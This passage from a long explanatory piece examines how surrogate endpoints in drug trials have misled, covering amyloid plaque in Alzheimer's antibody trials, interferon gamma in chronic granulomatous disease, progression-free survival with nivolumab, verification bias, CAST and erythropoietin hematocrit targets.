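Donanemab removed the most plaque and had the largest clinical effect, as expected if plaque is a good surrogate. About 80% of patients on it fell below the threshold for plaque clearance, according to *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease*, a critical review of three antibody trials. Only a little over a quarter of patients did so on gantenerumab, which failed.

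The other comparisons are less clear because the drugs apart from donanemab removed similar amounts of plaque, between 55 and 66 centiloids, but their clinical results ranged from no benefit to 0.45 points. Chance could explain much of that spread, since the intervals overlap and both gantenerumab intervals include the benefit seen with lecanemab. Six trials of similar drugs provide limited evidence for trial-level surrogacy, and in one of them, ENGAGE, the drug cleared a lot of plaque with no clinical benefit.

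A plaque scan also does not show the drugs' main harm. Amyloid collects in the walls of blood vessels as well, and the vessels can leak when an antibody removes it. In pooled trials, 119 of every 1,000 people on an antibody developed brain swelling, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. Most had no symptoms, but a few patients died. Patients who learn of the swelling may also guess that they are on the drug, which could bias the CDR-SB because it depends on interviews. The makers repeated their analyses without ratings taken after swelling appeared and obtained similar results, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

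### Aducanumab and accelerated approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, largely because of AIDS. A company that wins approval this way must then run a confirmatory trial to verify the benefit to patients. If that trial fails, the agency can withdraw the approval.

In an early trial of 197 patients, higher doses of Biogen's drug aducanumab removed more plaque and slowed decline more, according to *Second-generation anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*. Biogen then ran two trials of nearly identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later, with more data, Biogen announced that the high dose had worked in EMERGE. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had done slightly worse than those on placebo.

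Biogen's researchers suggested that dosing explained the conflict. Protocol changes partway through the trials had allowed more patients to receive the full dose, and EMERGE had enrolled more of its patients late enough to benefit from the changes. But the gap was modest. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 29% of patients achieved full dosing in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE. The researchers also proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so only another trial could have tested it.

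In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers voted almost unanimously that the clinical evidence did not show aducanumab to be effective. The agency gave the drug accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, on the grounds that a reduction in plaque was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It had not put that argument to the advisers, and three of them resigned after the approval.

By then, investigators had measured the final outcome in more than 3,000 people across two trials, and the results conflicted. Plaque measurements could not resolve the conflict, because aducanumab had removed plaque in both trials.

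Few patients received aducanumab. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, decided in 2022 to pay for it only within clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result.

Lecanemab followed the intended course. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023, again because it removed plaque, and full approval six months later, based on the results of the Clarity AD trial. In this case plaque removal correctly predicted that patients would benefit, but not how small the benefit would be.

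### The 2026 dispute over pooled results

In April 2026 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies in 20,342 people. Its summary, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, calls the effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months "trivial". The difference on the CDR-SB, a dementia severity scale, was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.24), according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to be associated with a meaningful benefit, and that research should turn to other mechanisms.

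Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to pooling the 17 trials. Twelve tested drugs that had missed their main goals, three tested aducanumab, and only two tested the drugs now in use. Bart De Strooper of University College London said the weak average followed arithmetically from combining these trials, in comments collected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's Disease* (2026). His colleague John Hardy, who has consulted for the makers of lecanemab and donanemab, argued that only the successful drugs remove amyloid.

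The objection is a good one, especially about the surrogate. An average over all seven antibodies cannot show whether drugs that remove more plaque help patients more. Researchers have to compare the drugs with one another, and those that removed little plaque are useful for that comparison. Solanezumab, which binds to soluble amyloid, removed little plaque and did little for patients, so its failure counts in favour of plaque as a surrogate.

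Even without pooling the trials, critics of the drugs have a point about the size of the benefit. Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at UCL, put the benefit in the individual trials at around 2% of the range of the tests, too little for a patient to notice. Susan Kohlhaas of the charity Alzheimer's Research UK replied that nobody has agreed on what counts as clinically meaningful, and that families value even a few months' delay. Their disagreement is less about the numbers than about whether a delay of about five months is worth the infusions, the repeated scans and the risk of swelling.

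### Why clearing plaque helps so little

Failure B is the most natural explanation. Amyloid contributes to the decline and the antibodies remove that contribution, but tau, inflammation and vascular damage continue. Paul Morgan, who directs a dementia research centre at Cardiff University, has called for research into what drives the disease after the amyloid has gone. Blood tests from the donanemab trial fit this account at least loosely. HMP Global Learning Network reports that patients with less plaque after treatment had larger falls in two forms of tau and in a marker of reactive support cells in the brain. They did not have larger falls in neurofilament light, a marker of damage to nerve fibres.

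The same analysis found that patients with less plaque after treatment declined more slowly, and the researchers suggested that donanemab had worked by removing plaque. That may be true, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. Nearly all the patients with the lowest plaque levels were on donanemab, so the analysis largely repeats the comparison between drug and placebo. Differences between patients before treatment could also confound the correlation. Zimmer and colleagues report that patients who cleared their plaque quickly enough to finish treatment within a year had begun with less plaque and higher cognitive scores, and fewer of them carried two copies of *APOE4*, the best-known genetic risk factor.

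The antibodies may instead be given too late. Plaque builds up for a decade or two before symptoms appear, and by then tau may be spreading independently of amyloid. On this account, amyloid is the main cause, but removing it from a patient who already has symptoms does little to stop the disease. The donanemab trial found no significant difference in tau scans between drug and placebo, as one would expect if tau no longer depended on plaque.

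Donanemab's results in patients with less tau, often taken as support for earlier treatment, depend heavily on the choice of units. On the trial's main scale, a 144-point measure of thinking and daily function, the drug reduced decline by 35% in patients with low or medium tau and by 22% in all patients together. On the CDR-SB, however, *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports that the drug reduced decline by 0.67 points in the first group and 0.70 points in all patients. Patients with less tau decline more slowly, so a similar number of points is a larger percentage of their decline.

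A more radical possibility is that plaque is largely a by-product, which would make this a case of failure A. The genetic evidence doesn't rule that out. If the soluble clumps do the damage and plaques are merely where amyloid ends up, people who produce more amyloid will have both more plaque and more dementia, even though the plaque is harmless. Edo Richard, the review's senior author, points to an "absence of correlation between amyloid removal and clinical benefit" in Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect*.

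Donanemab is hard to reconcile with the strong form of this view, because it binds to a modified form of amyloid found in plaques and has the best clinical result of the four drugs. It could still work by removing soluble clumps, if immune cells that clear a plaque also remove the clumps around it. Even so, the explanation that plaque is purely a by-product seems the least likely of these. Failure B and late treatment are harder to tell apart, and both may be true.

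### Long-term follow-up

Patients who start antibodies early should keep their lead over those who start late if the drugs slow the disease itself, but the late starters should catch up once treated if the drugs only ease symptoms, as older dementia drugs do. The donanemab trial allowed this comparison because patients on placebo switched to the drug after 76 weeks and investigators followed both groups to three years.

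Zimmer and colleagues, who all work for the drug's maker, Eli Lilly, report that the drug's benefit grew over time. At three years, the early starters had declined 1.2 points less than similar people in ADNI, a long-running study of patients who had not taken anti-amyloid drugs. They were also 27% less likely than the late starters to have moved to a worse stage of the disease.

Hazan, Liu and Howard (2026), in *Long-term extension data do not robustly support clinical disease course modification*, compared the CDR-SB scores of early and late starters, which the Lilly team had plotted on separate graphs. Both groups had worsened by about 4 points after three years. Lilly estimated that treatment saved early starters 6.9 months and late starters 5.6 months, a difference of only 1.3 months. Early starters' lower risk of reaching a worse stage doesn't contradict this, since they could have gained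 that advantage while the late starters were still on placebo.

If the late starters really did catch up, that result is hard to reconcile with most accounts of the drug. Under Failure B, an extra 18 months with less amyloid should give the early starters a lasting lead, and if the problem is late treatment, those who waited should do worse. But only about half of each original group completed the three years, so the groups may no longer be comparable. The investigators also set no hypothesis in advance about whether the early starters would keep their lead, a weakness that *What should convince a clinician of disease modification in Alzheimer's disease* (2026) points out.

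Lecanemab's follow-up is longer and has a similar gap. BioArctic's *Five-year data of continuous Leqembi® treatment show increasing benefit over time* (2026) announces the results for lecanemab, which is sold as Leqembi. BioArctic is a partner of Eisai, which developed the drug with Biogen. After five years, patients on lecanemab had declined 2.05 points less than the ADNI data predicted, up from 1.00 point at three years (EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026)). Two points would matter to almost any patient. But there was no randomised placebo group after 18 months, and only 351 patients stayed on lecanemab for all five years. People who are doing well are more likely to keep coming for infusions, which would widen the difference from the ADNI prediction even if the drug had stopped working.

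### Prevention trials and drugs for other pathways

Trials in people who have plaque but no symptoms are the best test of whether treatment comes too late. A large benefit would support that explanation, and a modest one would support failure B. No benefit despite thorough clearance would make it plausible again that plaque is a by-product of the disease.

The results so far are limited. Solanezumab failed in a four-and-a-half-year trial of 1,169 people without symptoms, but plaque continued to accumulate in those who took it, so the trial didn't test whether clearing plaque helps. Results for gantenerumab were more hopeful in people with inherited Alzheimer's mutations. The physician Sonja Blum describes a possible delay in symptoms among people who took it for eight years or more, with no measurable benefit from shorter treatment. The longest-treated group had only 22 people, whose risk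 of decline was about half that of the comparison group (hazard ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 1.03). The interval barely includes no effect, and the comparison was not randomised.

TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, which is testing donanemab before symptoms appear, was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). Alzforum's *Scientists Ask What Plaque Clearance Means for the Long Haul* names two more such studies: AHEAD 3-45, which uses lecanemab, and DIAN-TU Tau NexGen, which combines lecanemab with an antibody against tau in people with inherited mutations.

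Drugs that act on tau test failure B by targeting a contributor other than plaque. In November 2026 researchers presented interim results for diranersen, which reduces the brain's production of tau. Volpe (2026) reports in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that patients on the 60-milligram dose declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who had started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the CDR-SB. That is larger than any antibody's difference in the table, though it was measured over a longer period than in most of those trials. It also comes from the most impressive dose in a mid-sized phase 2 trial, and such results often shrink in larger trials. If a larger trial confirms the result, it will mean that tau does damage that doctors can prevent without clearing plaque. That would be consistent with failure B, but also with amyloid having started the process years before.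 A trial that gave patients with symptoms either both kinds of drug or only one could show how much clearing plaque adds once tau is under control.

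## Interferon gamma in chronic granulomatous disease: a benefit the laboratory test missed

Drugs improved HDL cholesterol and amyloid plaque levels far more than they helped patients. Interferon gamma is an example of the opposite problem, failure C (the false negative). In chronic granulomatous disease, it prevented most serious infections but produced no detectable change in the laboratory measurements that doctors expected it to improve.

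### Cells that swallow microbes but can't kill them

Chronic granulomatous disease is a rare inherited disorder that affected about 4,000 people worldwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Therapy Offers Hope for the Immune-Impaired* (1991). It impairs phagocytes, the white blood cells that swallow bacteria and fungi. When a healthy phagocyte swallows a microbe, the enzyme NADPH oxidase converts oxygen into superoxide, which the cell uses to make chemicals that kill the microbe. Patients have a fault in one of six genes for this enzyme, as Leiding, Pettiford and colleagues explain in *How I Treat* (2026). Their phagocytes still swallow bacteria but make little or no superoxide, so certain species survive. Patients suffer repeated pneumonia, liver abscesses and bone infections, often from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* or the mould *Aspergillus*.

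Interferon gamma is a protein that immune cells release to activate phagocytes. In early laboratory experiments, it increased superoxide production in phagocytes from patients whose enzyme still worked a little. Ezekowitz, Dinauer and colleagues then gave patients two injections and reported in *Partial Correction of the Phagocyte Defect* that the patients' phagocytes partly recovered.

These results suggested two surrogates, the amount of superoxide a patient's cells produce and the number of bacteria those cells kill in a dish. Both measure the defect that causes the infections, so they were more plausibly on the causal pathway than HDL cholesterol was. Superoxide also predicts survival. *Interferon-gamma 1b-induced gene expression alters neutrophil function* (Ambruso, Briones and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 227 patients in which those whose cells made more residual superoxide survived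 longer.

### Choosing between bacterial killing and infections

Thomas Fleming, who helped plan the main trial, recalled in his Institute of Medicine talk that the planners had intended to use bacterial killing as the endpoint. Counting infections instead would have meant giving half the children placebo injections three times a week for months, which the planners were reluctant to do. Fleming and Powers add that a laboratory endpoint would have made the trial smaller and shorter.

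But the planners also worried that the surrogate might mislead them. They settled on a 12-month trial with interim analyses, so they could stop early if the answer became clear. The primary endpoint was the time to a patient's first serious infection, one that required a hospital stay and antibiotics by injection or drip. Investigators also monitored phagocyte function, the surrogate.

*A controlled trial of interferon gamma to prevent infection* (1991) reports results for 128 patients with a median age of 15. The trial randomly assigned 63 of them to interferon gamma and 65 to placebo, for up to a year.

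| | Interferon gamma | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 63 | 65 |
| Patients with at least one serious infection | 14 (22%) | 30 (46%) |
| Serious infections in total | 20 | 56 |

Chance would very rarely produce a difference this large (P = 0.0006 for the time to first infection). Fleming and Powers put the reduction in the rate of serious infections at 70%. The raw totals give a slightly smaller reduction of 63% (0.32 infections per patient against 0.86), probably because they aren't adjusted for how long investigators followed each patient.

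Superoxide production did not change significantly, and according to Fleming and Powers the drug had no detectable effect on bacterial killing either. If the planners had kept bacterial killing as their only endpoint, they would have recorded a failure and might well have abandoned the drug. Instead, the FDA approved it based on the infection results.

Doctors are less sure how much interferon gamma helps patients today. Leiding and colleagues point out that the 1991 trial took place before patients routinely took antifungal drugs. Small studies since then have found no difference in infections between patients who take preventive antimicrobials alone and those who add interferon gamma. A recent meta-analysis supported the drug, but the 1991 trial carried 80% of the weight. Leiding and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case. The uncertainty is about what the drug adds to modern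 treatment. In the 1991 trial, it clearly prevented infections, even though the laboratory tests gave no reason to expect that it would.

### How the drug might work

Leiding and colleagues still describe the mechanism as incompletely understood. In his talk, Fleming guessed that the cells might kill more bacteria, but not enough more for the test to detect, or that they might absorb more antibiotic. The trial provides some evidence against the second guess, because interferon gamma also helped patients who were not taking preventive antibiotics.

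Another possibility is that the drug restores superoxide in only some patients or some cells, and averages hide the effect. *Chronic Granulomatous Disease; fundamental stages in our understanding of CGD* reports that in a few patients, 1% to 20% of monocytes (one type of phagocyte) began to produce superoxide during treatment. A few working cells might protect a patient without changing the overall reading much. But *Immune-Based Anti-Staphylococcal Therapeutic Approaches* reports that interferon gamma increased superoxide only in cells from patients with a form of the disease linked to the X chromosome, and not in those whose cells made none to begin with. The trial found a benefit in patients with other forms too, so restored superoxide can't easily explain all of the benefit.

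The drug may instead help phagocytes kill without superoxide. Ambruso and colleagues took blood from nine patients before treatment and after their first and fourth doses. By the fourth dose, cells from six patients killed significantly more *Staphylococcus aureus*, two patients' cells showed no change, and one patient's did worse. Only three patients' cells made even a minimal amount of superoxide, and the amount was unrelated to how well the cells killed. After the first dose, levels of nitric oxide, another chemical that kills microbes, rose and several genes for antimicrobial proteins became more active.

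Nitric oxide is a plausible candidate, but the study is weak evidence for it. It had nine patients and no placebo group. The team made many comparisons without correcting most of them for chance findings, and it didn't block nitric oxide to see whether the extra killing disappeared. It also didn't measure whether the patients whose cells improved had fewer infections. Interferon gamma also acts on other parts of the immune system, and several small effects may add up.

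If the finding on bacterial killing holds up, the two surrogates failed for different reasons. Superoxide did not reflect the benefit because the drug mostly works by another route. Bacterial killing was closer to the right thing to measure, but the trial's test was too insensitive to detect the improvement, so a better assay would fix only this second failure.

### A surrogate that ranked two vaccines in the wrong order

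Failure C can occur even when the drug changes the surrogate somewhat. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) uses the interferon trial to argue that investigators will underestimate a drug when even part of its benefit bypasses the surrogate. The underestimate matters most when they are choosing between two treatments.

Fleming and Powers describe a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines. Aventis Pasteur's vaccine reduced cases by 85% (95% confidence interval 81% to 89%), and SmithKline Beecham's reduced them by 58% (51% to 66%). Yet the SmithKline Beecham vaccine produced the stronger antibody response on two leading laboratory measures, so anyone choosing by those results alone would have picked the less effective vaccine.

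The Aventis vaccine contained additional proteins from the bacterium. Fleming and Powers think the most likely explanation is the immune response to those proteins, which the two antibody tests didn't measure. A less likely explanation is that the antibodies lasted longer after one vaccine than after the other.

### Longer survival without slower tumour growth

Cancer trials often use progression-free survival, the time until a patient's tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. Fleming and Powers class it as an unvalidated surrogate, though one reasonably likely to predict benefit in some solid tumours if the effect is large. Progression-free survival missed a clear gain in survival from the cancer drug nivolumab.

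Nivolumab frees the immune system's T cells to attack the tumour by blocking PD-1, a receptor that restrains them. The CheckMate 057 trial compared it with docetaxel, a standard chemotherapy drug, in 582 patients with advanced non-squamous lung cancer, the more common of the two main groups of non-small-cell lung cancer. Their disease had worsened during or after earlier chemotherapy. Investigators assigned 292 patients to nivolumab and 290 to docetaxel. The primary endpoint was overall survival (*Nivolumab for Previously Treated Patients with Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer*).

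Patients on nivolumab lived for a median of 12.2 months, compared with 9.4 months on docetaxel, and their death rate was 27% lower (hazard ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.89). After a year, 51% of patients on nivolumab were alive, compared with 39% on docetaxel. But *Immune Checkpoint Blockade for Advanced NSCLC* notes that progression-free survival did not favour nivolumab. The median was 2.3 months on nivolumab and 4.2 months on docetaxel.

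The main reason seems to be that nivolumab helped a minority of patients for a long time. Tumours shrank substantially in 19% of patients on nivolumab and 12% on docetaxel, a modest difference. But those responses lasted a median of 17.2 months on nivolumab and 5.6 months on docetaxel, according to *Update in Immunotherapy for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*. The review also reports no survival difference between the drugs in patients whose tumours lacked PD-L1, the protein that activates PD-1, which suggests that the benefit was concentrated in some patients.

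The median, the usual summary of scan results, describes such a pattern poorly. If tumours grow within two months in 55 of 100 patients, median progression-free survival is under two months, whether the other 45 relapse in the third month or stay well for years. In CheckMate 057, the nivolumab median fell close to the first scan, at week 9. By one year the order had reversed, and *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports that more patients on nivolumab than on docetaxel were still free of progression, a sign of benefit in the scans that the median did not show.

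Oncologists also point to pseudo-progression, in which a tumour seems to grow before it shrinks, perhaps because immune cells have moved into it. On a scan, a patient who is responding would then look like a failure. This happens too rarely to explain much of the result. In CheckMate 017, a parallel trial in squamous lung cancer, nine patients on nivolumab, or 6.5%, responded after apparent growth (*PD-L1 biomarker testing for non-small cell lung cancer*). Nivolumab might also slow a tumour after it has started growing again, which progression-free survival does not measure because it ends at the first growth.

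In CheckMate 017, nivolumab improved both median progression-free survival (3.5 months against 2.8) and median overall survival (9.2 months against 6.0). For the same two drugs, progression-free survival therefore reflected the overall survival benefit in one kind of lung cancer but not in another.

### Why so few false negatives are on record

Investigators discovered these benefits only because they measured the final outcome regardless of the surrogate result. Drug developers, however, usually drop a drug that doesn't improve the surrogate, so nobody learns whether it would have helped. The opposite error has a good chance of being found, because a drug that does improve the surrogate goes on to a larger trial.

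This can distort the record. Suppose developers use a surrogate to screen 1,000 drugs, 100 of which would help patients.

| | Drug helps patients | Drug does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate improves | 70 | 90 |
| Surrogate stays flat | 30 | 810 |

The surrogate makes 90 false-positive errors and 30 false-negative errors, a ratio of three to one. Developers then run final-outcome trials of all 160 drugs that improved the surrogate and discover the 90 false positives. Of the 840 drugs with flat readings, suppose they test only 28, or one in 30, chosen at random. They should expect to find one false negative. If *t* is the share of drugs in each row that reach a final-outcome trial, the ratio on record is

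$$\frac{90 \times t_{\text{improved}}}{30 \times t_{\text{flat}}} = \frac{90 \times 1}{30 \times \tfrac{1}{30}} = 90$$

A reader of the published failures would conclude that this surrogate's errors almost always overstate a treatment's benefit. That conclusion would reflect what epidemiologists call verification bias. In studies of medical tests, this bias arises when only people who test positive have the definitive examination, so researchers never find most of the cases the test missed.

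Developers have an understandable reason not to run trials of drugs that fail to improve the surrogate. In the example, they find one useful drug per 2.3 trials of drugs that improved the surrogate, but only one per 28 trials of the others. Even when a surrogate misses nearly a third of all useful drugs, each rejected drug can seem too unlikely to work to justify a trial.

False positives can also go uncounted when a confirmatory trial ends without a result, as aducanumab's did. But evidence about an approved drug can still accumulate because patients take it, whereas few people ever take a drug that its developer has dropped.

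The known false negatives are also an unusual sample, because they tend to come from diseases in which the final outcome arrives quickly. Nearly half the placebo patients in the interferon trial had a serious infection within a year, so 128 patients were enough. Ellenberg observes that survival is a feasible endpoint in many advanced cancers because patients die so soon. Few sponsors would pay for a final-outcome trial of a treatment to prevent heart disease or dementia if the surrogate had shown no effect. False negatives may be just as common in those areas, but they would be much harder to find.

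This affects how to read any catalogue of surrogate failures. Fleming and Powers give many examples of off-target harm and few of missed benefit, but we would expect that imbalance even if missed benefits were common. The imbalance doesn't show that they are common, since nearly all the dropped drugs could be useless. Pooling trials to measure trial-level surrogacy doesn't solve the problem, because most of the drugs in such an analysis reached a large trial by doing well on some early measurement. To estimate how often surrogates miss a benefit, researchers would have to run final-outcome trials on a sample of drugs that didn't change the surrogate, and ask patients to take drugs that had so far shown no sign of working.

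## Heart-rhythm and anaemia drugs: better readings and more deaths

Two classes of drug improved the surrogate but harmed patients by another route (failure D). Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack, but those who took the drugs died more often than those who didn't. Erythropoietin corrected anaemia in people with kidney failure, but patients did worse when their doctors aimed for a normal blood count than when they aimed lower. The dose may also matter, because a surrogate that seems reliable for a moderate change may fail for a larger one.

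### Suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack

A ventricular premature beat is an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers before the next normal one is due. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Many sudden deaths result from ventricular fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. An extra beat can set off this rhythm, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would remove the trigger. They could check within days whether a drug reduced the extra beats by having the patient wear a portable recorder.

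Encainide and flecainide block channels that let sodium into heart muscle cells. The inflow of sodium makes a cell fire and excite its neighbours, so when some of the channels are blocked, cells fire less readily and the electrical signal spreads more slowly.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra beats saved lives. Its patients had survived a heart attack six days to two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Investigators first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and the related drug moricizine) on each patient. Patients stayed in the trial only if a drug removed at least 80% of their extra beats or at least 90% of their short runs of rapid beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage and 1,727 (75%) had responded. Investigators then randomly assigned each responder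 to the drug that had worked or to a placebo. The design favoured the drugs because everyone assigned to one had already shown the desired change in the surrogate.

On April 11, 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the data and "to its surprise" found more deaths among patients on encainide or flecainide, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The investigators stopped giving both drugs and published the results in the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

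| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 | |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6–4.5) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7–8.5) |

Over an average of ten months, the drugs caused roughly one additional death for every 21 patients treated. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among the 755 patients on a drug and 26 among the 743 on placebo.

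A doctor without a placebo group could easily have concluded that the drugs prolonged life. The investigators later found that patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress, and a 34% lower risk after adjustment for age, heart function and medical history. Patients whose readings improved on a drug did live longer, but largely because their hearts were healthier to begin with.

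### How the drugs caused deaths

The leading explanation is re-entry, in which an electrical wave travels around a loop of heart muscle and keeps exciting it. Normally a wave dies out because the muscle it has just crossed cannot fire again until it recovers. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, define the wavelength as the length of muscle that is still recovering behind the front of the wave:

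$$\text{wavelength} = \text{conduction speed} \times \text{recovery time}$$

A wave can keep circling only if the loop is longer than the wavelength. Suppose the signal travels at 50 cm per second and muscle recovers in a quarter of a second. The wavelength is then 12.5 cm, so a wave entering an 8 cm loop around a scar runs into muscle that hasn't recovered, and stops. If a drug slows the signal to 20 cm per second, the wavelength falls to 5 cm and the wave can circle indefinitely. Flecainide also lengthens the recovery time, which works against re-entry, so the slowing must be large enough to outweigh that effect. This is most likely in muscle short of blood, where the signal already travels slowly.

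The trial's data support this account. In *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995) counted the patients whose first event was angina, a non-fatal heart attack, or a cardiac death or arrest. If all of these events began with a shortage of blood to the heart, such episodes were about equally common in the two groups, with 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo. But 55 of the episodes on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. The drugs apparently made the episodes much more dangerous without causing more of them. However, Greenberg and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the deaths, and a sudden death doesn't reveal whether the heart was short of blood beforehand.

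*Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes animal experiments that also support this. Dogs with an acute shortage of blood to the heart developed dangerous rhythms, usually fibrillation, at flecainide concentrations that doctors consider normal in patients. Dogs with healed heart attacks developed dangerous rhythms only at concentrations about 20 times higher, and those rhythms were usually more stable.

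Slowed conduction probably doesn't account for every additional death. In the final count, 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo died of cardiac causes other than arrhythmia, mostly heart failure or shock after a new heart attack. Flecainide also weakens the heart's contractions, which could make either condition harder to survive.

Fleming classed CAST as failure D in his Institute of Medicine talk, but the harm was off-target only in the sense that the drugs didn't cause it by changing the number of extra beats. Encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats by blocking sodium channels, and the same blockade slows conduction, so a chemist can't easily remove the harm and keep the effect on the surrogate. Torcetrapib's harmful action, by contrast, was separate from its effect on HDL, so other drugs of its class could largely avoid it.

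CAST also didn't settle whether extra beats cause sudden death. Suppressing them may have saved some patients while the drugs killed a larger number, or it may have saved nobody, which would add failure A to failure D. A trial of a drug that suppressed extra beats harmlessly could have separated these possibilities, but the alternatives also proved dangerous. Lane and Tinker report that the second part of CAST found similar results for moricizine. They also describe SWORD, a trial of d-sotalol in patients with weak hearts after a heart attack, in which 5.0% of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1% on placebo (relative risk 1.65). D-sotalol lengthens the recovery time instead of slowing the signal, which by the formula above should make re-entry less likely. But a long recovery can also allow a cell to fire again before it has finished recovering, which sets off a different dangerous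 rhythm. Lane and Tinker caution that the trial didn't firmly establish that arrhythmia caused the deaths.

### Whether doctors applied CAST too widely

After CAST, guidelines advised against flecainide for patients with almost any structural abnormality of the heart, including thickened muscle and stable coronary disease. Two reviews, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025) and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026), argue that this advice went far beyond the evidence. Nearly four-fifths of CAST's patients joined within 30 days of a heart attack, only about a fifth had normal pumping function, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen or bypass blocked arteries. Many probably still had heart muscle that was short of blood, and flecainide seems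 most dangerous in such patients.

The newer evidence is mostly about atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder of the heart's upper chambers. In one comparison of patients with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of those on other rhythm drugs. The researchers matched the groups on recorded characteristics, but doctors who have been warned about flecainide tend to give it to healthier patients, which probably explains part of such a large gap. In another cohort of more than 5,000 patients, flecainide and similar drugs did not increase deaths overall, but patients with obstructed coronary arteries had much worse event-free survival on them than on sotalol (hazard ratio 3.80, 95% confidence interval 1.67 to 8.67).

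Tsiachris and colleagues call for randomised trials, and Karakasis and colleagues say the evidence is too weak to change practice. Their criticism of the guidelines is reasonable, because a trial in patients who have recently had a heart attack can't show what a drug does to everyone with a thickened heart. But it doesn't make suppressing extra beats a valid surrogate for preventing death. Many patients with atrial fibrillation take flecainide to relieve symptoms, whereas CAST's patients had few or no symptoms and took it only because extra beats predicted death.

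### Erythropoietin and the normal hematocrit

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Most patients on dialysis therefore become anaemic, which leaves them tired and short of breath. Doctors measure anaemia by the haematocrit, the percentage of blood volume that red cells occupy, or by the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. Three percentage points of haematocrit correspond to about 1 gram of haemoglobin per decilitre (g/dL). The US approved epoetin, a manufactured form of erythropoietin, in 1989.

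Raising haemoglobin from below 10 g/dL to just above it improved patients' quality of life and some measures of heart health, according to *Hypoxia-Inducible Factor and Its Role in the Management of Anemia*. Full correction seemed likely to help more, both because partial correction had helped and because dialysis patients with higher haematocrits lived longer in observational studies.

The Normal Hematocrit trial, reported in *The effects of normal as compared with low hematocrit values in patients* (Besarab, 1998), tested this in 1,233 dialysis patients who also had heart disease. Investigators assigned 618 patients to receive enough epoetin to reach a normal hematocrit of 42% and 615 to receive enough to stay at 30%. After 29 months, the normal-hematocrit group had 183 deaths and 19 nonfatal first heart attacks, compared with 150 deaths and 14 nonfatal first heart attacks in the other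 group. The risk ratio for death or heart attack was 1.3 (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.9), and the investigators halted the trial.

That interval made the harm look less certain than it was. Coyne (2012), in *The health-related quality of life was not improved by targeting higher hemoglobin*, compared the article with the full report that the FDA had held since 1996. The article did not make clear that its interval was adjusted for the investigators' repeated looks at the data. Without that adjustment, the interval for death or heart attack was 1.06 to 1.56, around a ratio of 1.28. For death alone the ratio was 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54). Patients assigned to the higher target also had no better physical function than the others, although the article had linked higher haemoglobin to better function. Coyne argues that doctors would have worried about epoetin much earlier if they had seen these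 results in the 1990s.

### Why the correlation and the trial disagreed

Within each of the trial's two groups, patients whose hematocrit was 10 points higher had about a 30% lower risk of death, as Relias Media's *Normal vs. Low Hematocrit Values in Patients with Cardiac Disease Receiving Hemodialysis* reports. Fleming used this figure to work out what the trial should have found. The higher dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points on average, so with a rise of 9 points, for example, the predicted relative risk of death is

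$$0.70^{9/10} \approx 0.73$$

or 27% fewer deaths. Fleming put the expected reduction at 25% or more, and the trial found almost 30% more deaths instead.

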